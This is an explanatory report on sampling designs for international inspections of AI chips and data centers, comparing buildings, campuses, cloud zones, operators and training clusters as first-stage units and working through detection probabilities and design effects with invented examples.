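# Choosing the first-stage unit for sampled inspections of AI compute: buildings, campuses, cloud zones, operators or training clusters

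## Inspecting AI compute by sample: terms and physical layout

AI compute is the hardware used to train and run AI models. Most of it consists of AI chips, which are processors, such as NVIDIA's H100, that perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Owners install these chips in data centers, which supply power and cooling for thousands of computers. Researchers who design international agreements on AI tend to start with the chips because they are physical objects whose number and location an outsider could verify. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, notes that data and algorithms are easy to copy.

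Such designs usually begin with a declaration, in which a state or company lists which AI chips it holds and where. Inspectors then check the declaration. Nuclear safeguards follow the same order. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), states report the amount and location of all nuclear material in their territory, and international inspectors regularly verify those reports at the declared facilities.

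Inspectors who cannot visit every site have to draw a sample, and they must first decide what each entry on their list represents. It could be a building, a campus of several buildings, a cloud company's zone, an operator, or a group of chips running one training job. The choice affects how likely any given chip is to be inspected and whether the inspectors know where to go after drawing the sample.

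### Why a sample and not a full count

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) estimates that one inspector might verify at least 1,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips each, checking every chip once a year would take about 20,000 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities worldwide, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit's inspections are slow because they include reading a chip's activity logs and looking for signs of tampering. Inspectors who only read serial numbers would work faster, but even at ten times the speed, about 2,000 would be needed.

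However, serial numbers alone may not be enough. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an inspection of exported chips in which the company would first send an inventory with serial numbers, a rack map and the shipping records. Inspectors would then visit the data center, compare a random sample of chips with the inventory, and photograph what they had checked. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, alleging that they had staged non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already smuggled to China. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should also test whether the equipment works, which takes longer. They consider on-site inspection effective but costly, and would reserve it for high-risk exports. *Hardware-Level Governance of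 AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that inspections could start now but are labour-intensive and leave the time between visits uncovered.

Politics also limits the number of visits. *Article X* of a draft treaty on superintelligence caps challenge inspections, which one party demands of another, at 20 a year in any one country. The cap does not cover routine visits, for which the IAEA is the better comparison. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the IAEA's workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate of tens of thousands of data centers worldwide, though only a small fraction are likely to house AI chips.

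Inspecting a sample of chips can be enough because a forbidden training run would use hundreds or thousands of them, and in Shavit's scheme a record of the run on any one chip is enough to prove it. He considers a case with ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10²⁵ operations. To have a 90% chance of catching that run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or roughly two for every hundred chips. This result depends on firmware that makes chips log their own activity. Without such logs, inspectors can confirm that a sampled chip is where its owner declared it, and perhaps little more.

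### Two draws

Shavit draws chips directly from the owner's full list, so the selected chips may be scattered over many buildings. He notes that sending an inspector may be worthwhile where one facility holds several of them, and suggests transporting chips to a neutral site as the alternative. Two-stage sampling groups the work from the start, because inspectors first draw places and then draw racks or chips only inside them. Survey statisticians do the same with city districts and homes, which spares them from listing every home in the country. Similarly, inspectors need a detailed rack map only for the places they have drawn.

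Suppose a state declares six data center buildings, A to F, each with 50 racks of AI chips. Buildings A, B and C stand on one campus, and D, E and F stand alone in different towns. The inspectors can enter two buildings this year and open five racks in each.

The inspectors use the declaration to write a sampling frame, which lists everything they might draw in the first round, with the information needed to find it. Each line of the frame is a first-stage unit, which survey textbooks call a primary sampling unit. Inside each selected unit, the inspectors draw second-stage units, which here are racks. A unit's inclusion probability is the chance that it is sampled.

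If each line of the frame is a building, the frame has six lines, and each building has an inclusion probability of 2/6. The inspectors could instead list sites, meaning places with defined boundaries that they can visit, and treat the campus as one site. The frame then has four lines, each with an inclusion probability of 2/4. If the inspectors draw the campus, they can still enter only one of its three buildings, which they pick at random.

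| | Frame of buildings | Frame of sites |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the frame | 6 | 4 |
| Chance of entering building A (on the campus) | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Chance of entering building D (alone) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Chance of opening a given rack in A | 1/30 | 1/60 |
| Chance of opening a given rack in D | 1/30 | 1/20 |

Both columns have the same chips and the same number of visits, but under the second frame a rack in D is three times as likely to be opened as a rack in A. A state that knew the rule would therefore put its forbidden work on the campus. The inspectors could correct for this by giving the campus a larger chance in the first draw, provided the declaration shows that it has three buildings. These probabilities and the number of places where a violation would be visible determine the detection probability, which is the chance that the sample contains at least one such place.

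A sample cannot include a building that is missing from the sampling frame. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the search for hidden data centers as a separate task from accounting for known ones. Sampling from declarations helps only with accounting for known data centers, so a state with a secret data center could still pass every inspection of its declared ones.

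### From chip to campus

AI chips sit in servers, computers in metal cases that often hold eight chips each. Servers sit in racks, tall cabinets that supply power and network connections. Racks stand in rows in a hall, a large room in a data center building, and a building may have one hall or several. A campus is a group of such buildings close together that share infrastructure or management. No server, rack, hall or building is split between two larger units, so at any moment a chip is in only one rack, one hall and one building.

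The names of these units are less consistent than the way they nest. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 links 72 chips across a whole rack into what is effectively one machine, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls the whole rack a server. The term "data center" is looser still. Scher and Thiergart apply it to buildings, or parts of buildings, that mainly house computers, so two companies in two halls of the same building could each declare a data center. A campus has no fixed edge like a building's outer walls, so inspectors who want to list campuses need a boundary rule, a written test for which buildings belong together.

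Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of hardware and memory failures. This suggests that a list of chips by building would go out of date slowly unless an owner moved chips on purpose, though the study covers only one installation and the figure leaves out upgrades and sales. A violator might move chips between visits, and for this case Scher and Thiergart propose cameras and controls at the data center's perimeter.

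### Zones, companies and clusters

Other groupings do not follow building boundaries. Cloud companies sell computing time by region, which is a broad geographic area, and by availability zone, which is a separately powered group of data centers within a region. A zone's label does not necessarily identify any building.

A chip's facility operator, hardware owner and tenant can be different companies. The operator runs the building, its power and its cooling. The owner may rent floor space from the operator, and the tenant rents space, chips or computing time from either of them. One firm can fill all three roles, and a new contract can change any of them while the chip stays in its rack. An agreement could also bring more companies' chips into the same building. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, owners of small groups of chips might have to move them into a larger data center and keep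 using them remotely. Scher and Thiergart also favour gathering chips in fewer places, and they attribute the benefit mainly to the chips' location rather than to who owns or uses them.

A training cluster is a set of chips networked to work on one training job. Large jobs run for weeks or months, and when one ends, the operator can assign the same chips to another customer or divide them among smaller jobs. A cluster can also span more than one building. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. They chose this deliberately pessimistic assumption so that their proposals would still work if it came true.

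The diagram below follows one invented chip for four weeks.

```
CHIP 0417

PLACE: one answer at each level, the same every week
  server 12 > rack C7 > hall 2 > building B > North campus

CLOUD LABEL: names no building
  zone 1b, in region West

COMPANIES: several at once
  Alder    runs building B          (facility operator)
  Birch    owns the chip            (hardware owner)
  Cedar    rents computing time     (tenant, weeks 1 and 2)
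  Dogwood  rents computing time     (tenant, weeks 3 and 4)

WORK: changes with the job
  week 1   training cluster X, all in building B
  week 2   training cluster X, all in building B
  week 3   answers users' questions, in no training cluster
  week 4   training cluster Y, in building B and another city
```

The chip stays in building B throughout the month, but it is associated with three companies at a time. These are Alder, Birch and a tenant, and the tenant changes halfway through the month. In a sampling frame of companies, the chip could therefore appear under all three and have three chances of selection instead of one, unless the rules specify which company's role counts. In a frame of training clusters, it would appear under X, then under no cluster, then under Y.

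For real chips, by contrast, outsiders know more about who owns them than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips (78%) to an owning company. The facilities it has identified house only 15% of the chips. Epoch AI looked only for large data centers that it could confirm from public sources, so a wider search would find more. For now, a frame of hardware owners would be much easier to compile from public information than a frame of buildings, and inspectors who wanted to sample buildings would depend on declarations that give addresses.

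### Where matters stand in December 2026

No international agreement in force provides for inspectors to sample AI data centers. The nearest existing practice is in US export control, where Avellar and Grunewald class on-site inspection as an established method. Elsewhere the idea appears only in research papers and draft agreements, where it is common. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that engineers are still building the technology to check what chips are doing. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, posted the most recent overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, on 1 December 2026. He expects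 that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on other means, such as inspectors and satellites.

The proposals seldom specify which units inspectors would list. Shavit would sample chips. Scher and Thiergart would have states report data centers, where inspectors would look for a random sample of the expected chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) refers to locating clusters, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose routine visits to "top-tier facilities" without defining the term.

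The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to providing a usable list. It would require each state to submit a register of its "covered chip clusters" and update it at least every 90 days, giving the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. A covered cluster is any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (16 H100-equivalents). The draft counts chips as networked if they are in the same place, if fast enough links join them, or if they are connected to perform workloads together. Two buildings joined by a fast cable would seem to be two clusters under the first test but one under the second. The clusters must be in declared "facilities", a term the draft does not include in its twenty definitions.

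## What the inspection must establish, and what a usable unit needs

Which unit suits an inspection depends on what the inspectors want to confirm. A declaration of AI chips contains three claims:

- Presence: the declared chips are where the declaration places them.
- Completeness: no large group of chips is missing from the declarations.
- Use: the chips do only the work that companies have declared.

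This division adapts the one by Baker and colleagues. They treat the presence of chips mainly as evidence of completeness, since a chip missing from its declared location may be running in a hidden one.

Inspectors cannot make up for a weak check on one claim with a strong check on another, because a violator will cheat where detection is least likely. Suppose inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing missing chips, a 60% chance of noticing forbidden work and a 20% chance of finding a hidden data center. A violator would build the hidden data center, so the whole scheme would have about a 20% chance of detecting the violation. Small violations of two claims can also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest a margin of safety, such as halving the threshold for each check.

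### Are the declared chips there?

To test presence, inspectors draw a random sample of chips from the list and look for them, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) proposes.

Scher and Thiergart, who propose the same check, would first have states count the AI chips in each data center and keep a registry up to date. Their wording suggests that inspectors would visit every reported data center and sample only inside it, which would make a first-stage draw unnecessary. Baker and colleagues would check random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, perhaps exempting users with few chips. They consider a registry of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary. Without one, inspectors could still count the chips in a building but could not tell whether the owner had borrowed some from another site for the day.

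Even a rough count can expose a false declaration. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector who expects a very large number of chips but finds a facility that could not house them has grounds for an investigation without reading any serial numbers.

Buildings and campuses fit this claim because inspectors can go to them. An availability zone or an operator is usable only once someone has listed its addresses. A training cluster fits badly because an owner must also account for idle chips, which belong to no cluster.

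### Is any large group missing?

Inspectors cannot find undeclared chips by sampling only from the owner's declared list. If a building holds 5,000 chips and the owner declares 4,000, inspectors who draw serial numbers from the declaration will find every chip they ask for. To find the other thousand, they have to select chips in the building and check whether they are on the list.

Baker calls these visits "undeclared item inspections". The inspectors count the chips in the server rooms, read the identifiers of some that they pick themselves, and look into rooms that supposedly hold none. They also check the building's layout for secret rooms. Other inspectors watch the exits, because staff could carry chips to an area that the team has already searched. This requires an enclosed place that inspectors can search as a whole, so buildings and campuses again fit better than the other units.

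Inspectors who visit every declared building will still miss chips in an undeclared one. Nuclear inspections have had the same problem. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, but the same system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. The IAEA has investigated sites in four states that turned out to be undeclared facilities. It learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it was using exceptional powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the Gulf War.

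Smaller hidden sites are harder to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects inspectors to know of the large clusters but warns that violators might have small secret data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It recognised every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) and missed all four below that size. A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or supermarket's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

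The other approach is bookkeeping, for which a company is the most useful unit. Inspectors can compare the number of chips an owner has bought with the total it declares across all its sites. This works for the hardware owner, whose name is on the sales records, but less well for a facility operator that only rents out space. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the 4.5 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has not linked to a named company. They expect about a million to remain unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

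Older chips are a particular weakness of chip registries. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that a registry covering most chips is hard to evade by training across scattered sites, because such training is less efficient and so needs more hardware. However, a violator could exceed a computing limit unnoticed by adding old, unregistered chips to newer, tracked ones.

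### Is the work as declared?

Evidence of use comes from chip logs, network traffic and power consumption. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data center. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs match this record. The method needs a closed boundary around the network, so the cluster is the natural unit, though a building also works if it contains the whole network. The method does not address undeclared chips elsewhere.

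Clusters may be hard to visit, though. Baker and colleagues define a cluster as equipment and a data center as the facility that houses it. They also count a large set of dispersed chips as one cluster if a single entity controls it, so inspectors might have to travel to several towns to inspect one sampled cluster. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would avoid sampling by continuously monitoring chip use at every declared cluster.

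One advantage of sampling operators is that an operator can hold the job records for all its sites. But Shavit warns that several companies could each contribute a small fraction of their chips to one forbidden run. Inspectors who drew only one of these companies could find little of the run. He proposes sampling from all owners as if they were one, which takes many more inspections.

Inspectors could also reach a cluster through a building. They would sample buildings, open some racks, and ask which jobs the chips had run and where else those jobs had run. With the chip logs that Shavit proposes, one visit could reveal a training run that had used several buildings.

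Checking how chips are used is also less practical today than counting them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Brundage and colleagues, who judge that the most demanding audits, which include hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. Harack and colleagues conclude that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, but that others would need major investment.

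### Seven tests for a first-stage unit

Whatever inspectors want to confirm, they need a unit they can sample and then visit. Seven tests help them decide whether a candidate unit will work.

1. Every chip belongs to exactly one unit. Inspectors can never draw a chip that belongs to none. If each line of the sampling frame has an independent 10% chance of selection, a chip on three lines has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³). Inspectors can correct for this only if they know how many lines each chip is on.
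2. Inspectors can list the units in advance. If a state could split or merge units after the draw, it could influence which chips the inspectors see.
3. The edges are visible on the ground. Otherwise the host can tell inspectors that the next hall belongs to a different unit, and the inspectors do not know which exits to watch.
4. One visit can cover the unit. The visit may be long: the IAEA's yearly stock check at a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days. But if a team has to tour three cities, staff can move chips ahead of it.
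5. The size is known. Inspectors need the number of chips, or their capacity, to give large units a larger chance of selection.
6. The unit stays the same between the draw and the visit. Short notice helps. States that have accepted the IAEA's stricter Additional Protocol must admit inspectors within two hours, where the earlier rule allowed 24. Baker also suggests making data centers keep each chip for a minimum period, so that an operator cannot always say that the requested chip has just left.
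7. Someone can grant access to all of it. A landlord may have no right to open a tenant's hall. A state can order both companies to admit inspectors, but only on its own territory.

| Test | Building | Campus | Availability zone | Operator | Training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip in exactly one unit | Yes: a chip is in one building at a time | Yes, if the boundary rule also covers buildings that stand alone | No: chips outside cloud services have no zone | Partly: only if the rules count a single company's role | No: idle chips have no cluster, and others change cluster |
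| Listed in advance | Yes: by address | Yes: by grouping addresses | Yes: by the cloud company's label | Yes: by company name | No: future jobs are unknown |
| Edges on the ground | Yes: walls and doors | Partly: some have a fence, others need a rule | No: the label names no building | No: only its separate sites have edges | Partly: staff can reconnect the cables |
| Covered by one visit | Yes: one team can watch the exits | Partly: a large campus needs a large team | Partly: it may include several sites | No, if it runs several sites | Partly: only if it is all in one place |
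| Size known | Yes, if owners declare chips by building | Yes: by adding up its buildings | Partly: companies would have to declare chips by zone | Yes: by adding up its sites | Partly: only for the current job |
| Same at draw and visit | Yes, though staff can move chips in or out | Yes, apart from new buildings | Partly: the cloud company can redefine it | Partly: buildings change hands | No: it can end with the job |
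| Access to all of it | Partly: tenants may control some halls | Partly: several companies may share it | Partly: the cloud company may rent its space | Partly: it may have tenants, or sites abroad | Partly: it may cross companies and borders |

These verdicts follow from how each unit is defined, and a well-written agreement could improve several of them. For example, the building would pass the access test if the agreement required every tenant to admit inspectors. The agreement could also require cloud companies to declare their chips by zone, or specify that only the facility operator counts when a chip is linked to several companies.

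Other failures are harder to fix. An agreement cannot give a company a boundary that inspectors can see, and it could keep a training cluster unchanged only by restricting which jobs the owner may run. Buildings and campuses are therefore the only candidates that inspectors can both list beforehand and find when they arrive. Zones and operators can still be useful for grouping the buildings on the list.

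### Drawing serial numbers instead

Inspectors could avoid many of these problems by sampling individual chips, because each serial number should belong to one chip and they would not need a rule for where one unit ends and the next begins.

The sample can also be small. Suppose the list has N chips and that examining any one of M of them would reveal the violation. A single draw misses all M with probability 1 − M/N, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − M/N)ⁿ. For a detection probability of p, inspectors therefore need

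n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N).

Baker multiplies this formula by the number of times a year inspectors repeat the check. With 20.2 million chips on the list, 10,000 of them in violation and a target of 90%, n is about 4,650. If 100,000 chips are in violation, about 460 draws are enough. How the chips are spread over buildings doesn't matter, but every chip in violation must be on the list.

Sampling chips directly would require a lot of travel. If the 20.2 million chips sat in 2,020 buildings of 10,000 each, inspectors who drew 4,650 serial numbers would have to visit about 1,820 of the buildings, checking two or three chips in each. That is more than half the number of verification activities the IAEA carries out in a year, which is about 3,000. Two-stage sampling avoids this, because a team already inside a building can check another fifty chips with little extra effort. Baker's scheme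 also starts with a particular facility, and inspectors draw from the identifiers reported there.

Another option is to have chips sent to inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests for exported chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, would draw serial numbers from a central registry and ask the users to send in those chips. Users would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check each chip and send it back, and the bureau could lend a replacement in the meantime. If a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or never arrived, the bureau would investigate or inspect the site.

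This saves inspectors the journey and keeps them out of the data center. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, though nobody yet uses it to verify export controls. The offices would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a swapped serial number, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The method may also be harder to use with some hardware. Shavit could assume in 2023 that chips sat in easily removable servers, but removing one chip is probably harder when a whole rack works as a single machine.

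A chip's return is evidence that it was close enough to arrive in time. That may be all an export regulator needs to know, since its main concern is whether the chip has left the permitted country. The return does not establish which building the chip came from, how it was used there or whether undeclared chips were beside it.

Remote checks have a similar limit. Some chips could answer signals from servers at known locations, and the delay would show the farthest each chip could be from the server. If most chips did this, inspectors could track them without drawing a sample, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* adds that it would itself be a warning if a large group stopped responding. But the method may reveal only a general location, and Avellar and Grunewald note that it does not work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

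Drawing a sample of serial numbers also requires a registry that does not yet exist. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips already in use. The US bureau has export records with quantities and buyers, but these count past shipments, not the chips at a site today. Its rules require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from data centers approved under a special programme. Avellar and Grunewald would like a registry to include chips re-exported from one foreign country to another, but they doubt that every government would cooperate.

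If the registry listed only serial numbers and owners, inspectors would have to ask each owner where a selected chip was, and the owner could move it before answering. The registry would therefore need to list an address for every chip to support on-site checks, and inspectors could compile a list of buildings from those addresses.

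## Buildings or campuses: detection, precision and cost

Inspectors can work from a list of either buildings or campuses, so the choice depends partly on how much they can find with each when staff is limited. A fair comparison therefore assumes the same budget for both, even if that budget allows different numbers of visits.

Suppose a state declares 60 campuses with five buildings each, or 300 buildings in all. Each trip costs four team-days for travel and preparation, plus two team-days for every building the team enters. The budget is 168 team-days. These figures are invented, and they allow two plans:

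- Building plan: inspectors draw from a list of 300 buildings and make a separate trip to each one. A building costs 4 + 2 = 6 team-days, so they can enter 28.
- Campus plan: inspectors draw from a list of 60 campuses and enter every building on each one. A campus costs 4 + (5 × 2) = 14 team-days, so they can visit 12 campuses and enter 60 buildings.

The campus plan covers more than twice as many buildings because the team pays for travel once per campus. Survey organisers group their interviews for the same reason. According to the United Nations' *Designing Household Survey Samples*, interviewing 1,000 households in 50 places is much cheaper than interviewing 1,000 scattered ones, but the results are less reliable because neighbours tend to be alike.

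### The chance of finding a violation

Let N be the number of units on the list, n the number that inspectors draw, and d the number of bad units, meaning those where a visit would reveal the violation. There are C(N, n) different samples of n units, and C(N − d, n) of them contain no bad unit. If every sample is equally likely, the chance of missing every bad unit is

C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

and the detection probability is 1 minus this number. Wendelberger, in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, uses an equivalent formula for nuclear inventories at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. The simpler formula for sampling chips allowed inspectors to draw the same chip twice, which hardly matters with millions of chips but does matter with 60 campuses.

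For now, assume that a team always recognises a violation when it enters a bad building. The detection probabilities are then:

- One bad building: 28/300 = 0.09 under the building plan and 12/60 = 0.20 under the campus plan.
- Five bad buildings on one campus: 1 − (272/300 × 271/299 × 270/298 × 269/297 × 268/296) = 0.39 under the building plan. The campus plan still has only one bad unit on its list, so the probability stays at 0.20.
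- Five bad buildings on five campuses: still 0.39 under the building plan, which ignores campuses. The campus plan now has five bad units on its list, so the probability is 1 − (48/60 × 47/59 × 46/58 × 45/57 × 44/56) = 0.69.

The campus plan is better in the first and last cases but worse when all five bad buildings are on one campus. Wherever the bad buildings are, inspectors enter an average of one under the campus plan and about 0.5 under the building plan. But if all five are on one campus, inspectors following the campus plan find all of them in 20% of samples and none in the other 80%. One is enough to reveal the violation, so the other four add nothing. Far more samples include at least one bad building when they are on different campuses.

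The campus plan has a higher detection probability than the building plan once the five bad buildings are spread over three campuses. Its detection probability is 0.36 when they are spread over two campuses and 0.49 when they are spread over three.

However, the violator decides where to put them. Under the campus plan, a state that fills a whole campus with forbidden work runs the same 20% risk as one that uses a single building. Training on one campus is also usually more efficient than training across distant sites, so the campus plan may be weakest against the violation that inspectors worry about most. The plan would be more likely to catch a state that diverted a few chips from each of many buildings.

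Inspectors who check plant shipments for pests have a similar problem. The International Plant Protection Convention's standard *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) has separate methods for shipments where the distribution of pests is unknown and for those where pests are clustered.

Inspectors do not know d in advance, so they must decide how large a violation they want to be able to detect. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA uses the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material. AI inspectors could similarly choose an amount of computing that matters and work out how many buildings it would fill. Shavit suggests that missing a run less than twice the permitted size may have limited consequences, because extra computing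 brings diminishing improvements in a model. If the smallest run that matters would fill five buildings, d is 5 on a list of buildings but could be anything from 1 to 5 on a list of campuses.

### How precisely inspectors can estimate compliance

Inspectors may also want to estimate how common a problem is, such as the share of buildings whose chip records are wrong. They then need a precise estimate, meaning one that would change little if they drew a different sample. Sixty buildings on 12 campuses usually give a less precise estimate than 60 buildings drawn independently. If one building has poor records, its neighbours may too, in which case visiting them adds little information.

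Survey statisticians measure this loss by the design effect. It is the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling plan, divided by its variance if inspectors had drawn the same number of units independently. (Variance measures how widely the estimate would vary between samples.) When inspectors enter the same number of buildings on each campus,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of buildings they enter per campus and ρ (rho) is the intra-class correlation, which measures how alike the buildings on one campus are. If ρ is 0, two buildings on the same campus are no more alike than any two on the list. If ρ is 1, every building on a campus gives the same result.

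*Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish et al., 1975) derives the formula from the variance of a sum. If the results from m buildings are uncorrelated, their sum has m times the variance of one result. If they are correlated, each result also shares variation with the m − 1 others, which adds m(m − 1)ρ times the variance of one result. Dividing the total, m + m(m − 1)ρ, by m gives the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

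With five buildings per campus and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + (4 × 0.3) = 2.2. The 60 buildings in the campus plan therefore have an effective sample size of 60/2.2, or about 27 independent buildings. The building plan has 28, so the inspectors would enter 32 more buildings under the campus plan and get a slightly less precise estimate. If 10% of buildings had wrong records, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way with 60 independent buildings and about 11 with 27.

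The two plans are equally precise when 60/(1 + 4ρ) = 28, which gives ρ of about 0.29. Below that, the campus plan is more precise. *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, by Kalton, Brick and Lê, provides the basis for this calculation and assumes that the sample is a negligible share of the list. But 12 campuses are a fifth of the 60 on the list, so visiting them leaves less to estimate. Correcting for this raises the break-even ρ to about 0.35.

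The design effect also helps explain the detection results. When all five bad buildings are on one campus, ρ for the violation is 1 and the design effect is 5, so the 60 buildings provide only as much information as 12 independent ones. If the bad buildings are instead on five different campuses, ρ is close to 0 and the 60 buildings provide nearly as much information as 60 independent ones.

### How alike are buildings on one campus?

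The value of ρ depends on what inspectors measure. In household surveys, Kalton and colleagues put it near zero for age and sex, and at about 0.03 to 0.05 for many other variables. It can be high for access to a village clinic, because a village either has a clinic or does not. It may also be high for the quality of chip records, since one owner probably uses the same staff and software for the whole campus.

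Buildings on a campus may also share a generation of chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes an eight-building campus in Abilene, Texas, where the first four buildings to operate held NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. But hardware and use can vary even under a single owner. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), SpaceXAI filled its Memphis campus in phases, first with about 110,000 GB200 processors and later with the newer GB300. Three companies use the site. On such a campus, ρ could be high for record-keeping and much lower for the work the chips do.

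Nobody has measured ρ for AI sites, so the values here are only illustrations. It would be hard to estimate from public data. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI usually infers a site's chips from who owns them and when the site opened. Buildings with the same owner and opening date will therefore look alike in its data even if they contain different chips.

According to the United Nations handbook, survey designers can calculate the design effect only after a survey, though they can borrow a value from an earlier one. The handbook recommends assuming 2.0 if no better estimate is available. If inspectors entered five buildings per campus, that would imply ρ = 0.25, but a rule for households may not suit data centers. AI inspectors would do better to enter at least two buildings on some campuses in their first year and estimate ρ from the results. If they entered five per campus and found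 a design effect of 1.8, ρ would be (1.8 − 1)/4 = 0.2.

They could also reduce the effect of similarity by grouping the campuses before the draw, for example by owner, and drawing some from every group. Kalton and colleagues show that only the similarity remaining within each group then adds to the design effect. If grouping by owner lowered ρ from 0.3 to 0.1, the 60 buildings in the campus plan would give the precision of about 43 independently drawn buildings instead of 27.

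### Drawing campuses first and buildings second

Inspectors could also sample in two stages, first selecting campuses and then only one or two buildings on each. The table compares four ways to use 168 team-days.

| Plan | Buildings entered | Detection: one bad building | Detection: five bad on one campus | Detection: five bad on five campuses | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
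| 28 buildings from one list | 28 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 28 |
| 28 campuses, one building each | 28 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 28 |
| 21 campuses, two buildings each | 42 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 32 |
| 12 campuses, all five buildings | 60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 27 |

Drawing 28 campuses and entering one building on each costs the same as the building plan and is at least as good in every column. The building plan can send two teams to the same campus by chance, so its 28 buildings fall on only about 23 campuses on average. Inspectors could combine those trips and use the savings to enter about 32 buildings. This would raise the building plan's probability of detecting five bad buildings on one campus to 0.43, still below the campus plan's 0.47.

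The advantage is larger when inspectors want a high chance of detection. If 5% of items are defective, Wendelberger's tables show that inspectors need to sample 54 items from a list of 300, or 38 from a list of 60, to be 95% confident of finding at least one defect. In the example, three entirely bad campuses are 5% of the 60 campuses, and their 15 buildings are 5% of the 300 buildings. Entering 54 buildings on separate trips would take 324 team-days, and entering every building on 38 campuses would take 532. But any building on an entirely bad campus would reveal the violation, so inspectors could enter one building on each of 38 campuses, which would take 228 team-days.

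Entering two buildings per campus gives the most precise estimate in the table. Aliaga and Ren (2006) explain that the best number depends on ρ and on the cost of reaching a group relative to the cost of each interview. The standard formula is

best number per campus = √[(trip cost / building cost) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a trip takes 4 team-days, each building takes 2 and ρ = 0.3, the formula gives about 2.2 buildings per campus. If a trip took 20 team-days because inspectors had to travel abroad and arrange access, it would give about 4.8, and they might as well enter all five buildings. The return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose require no trips, so inspectors would have no reason to group the chips they draw. They expect the requests to add little work at data centers, where staff already swap out faulty chips.

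Entering a second building on a campus also helps when inspectors can overlook a violation, because it gives them another chance to notice it. Suppose five bad buildings are on one campus and inspectors recognise the violation in only half of the bad buildings they enter. The detection probability falls to 0.21 for the building plan, 0.23 with one building per campus, 0.26 with two and 0.19 with all five, so two buildings per campus is now the best of the four plans.

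Inspectors should choose those two buildings from across the campus, since neighbouring ones may have been built in the same phase. They also need to stop staff from carrying chips from the other buildings into the selected ones. Scher and Thiergart think joint monitoring of a data center's entrances is highly feasible within two years, and expect existing fences and cameras to be enough if both sides can monitor them.

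### When one campus is much larger than the rest

Real sites vary greatly in size. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 sites with enough power for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment in total, an average of about 160 megawatts (MW) each. Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW, and the five largest sites together had about 28% of the total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger, China, at 7% of that of Colossus 2.

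Epoch AI estimates that the list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, which is a different measure from the 15% of frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten reported.

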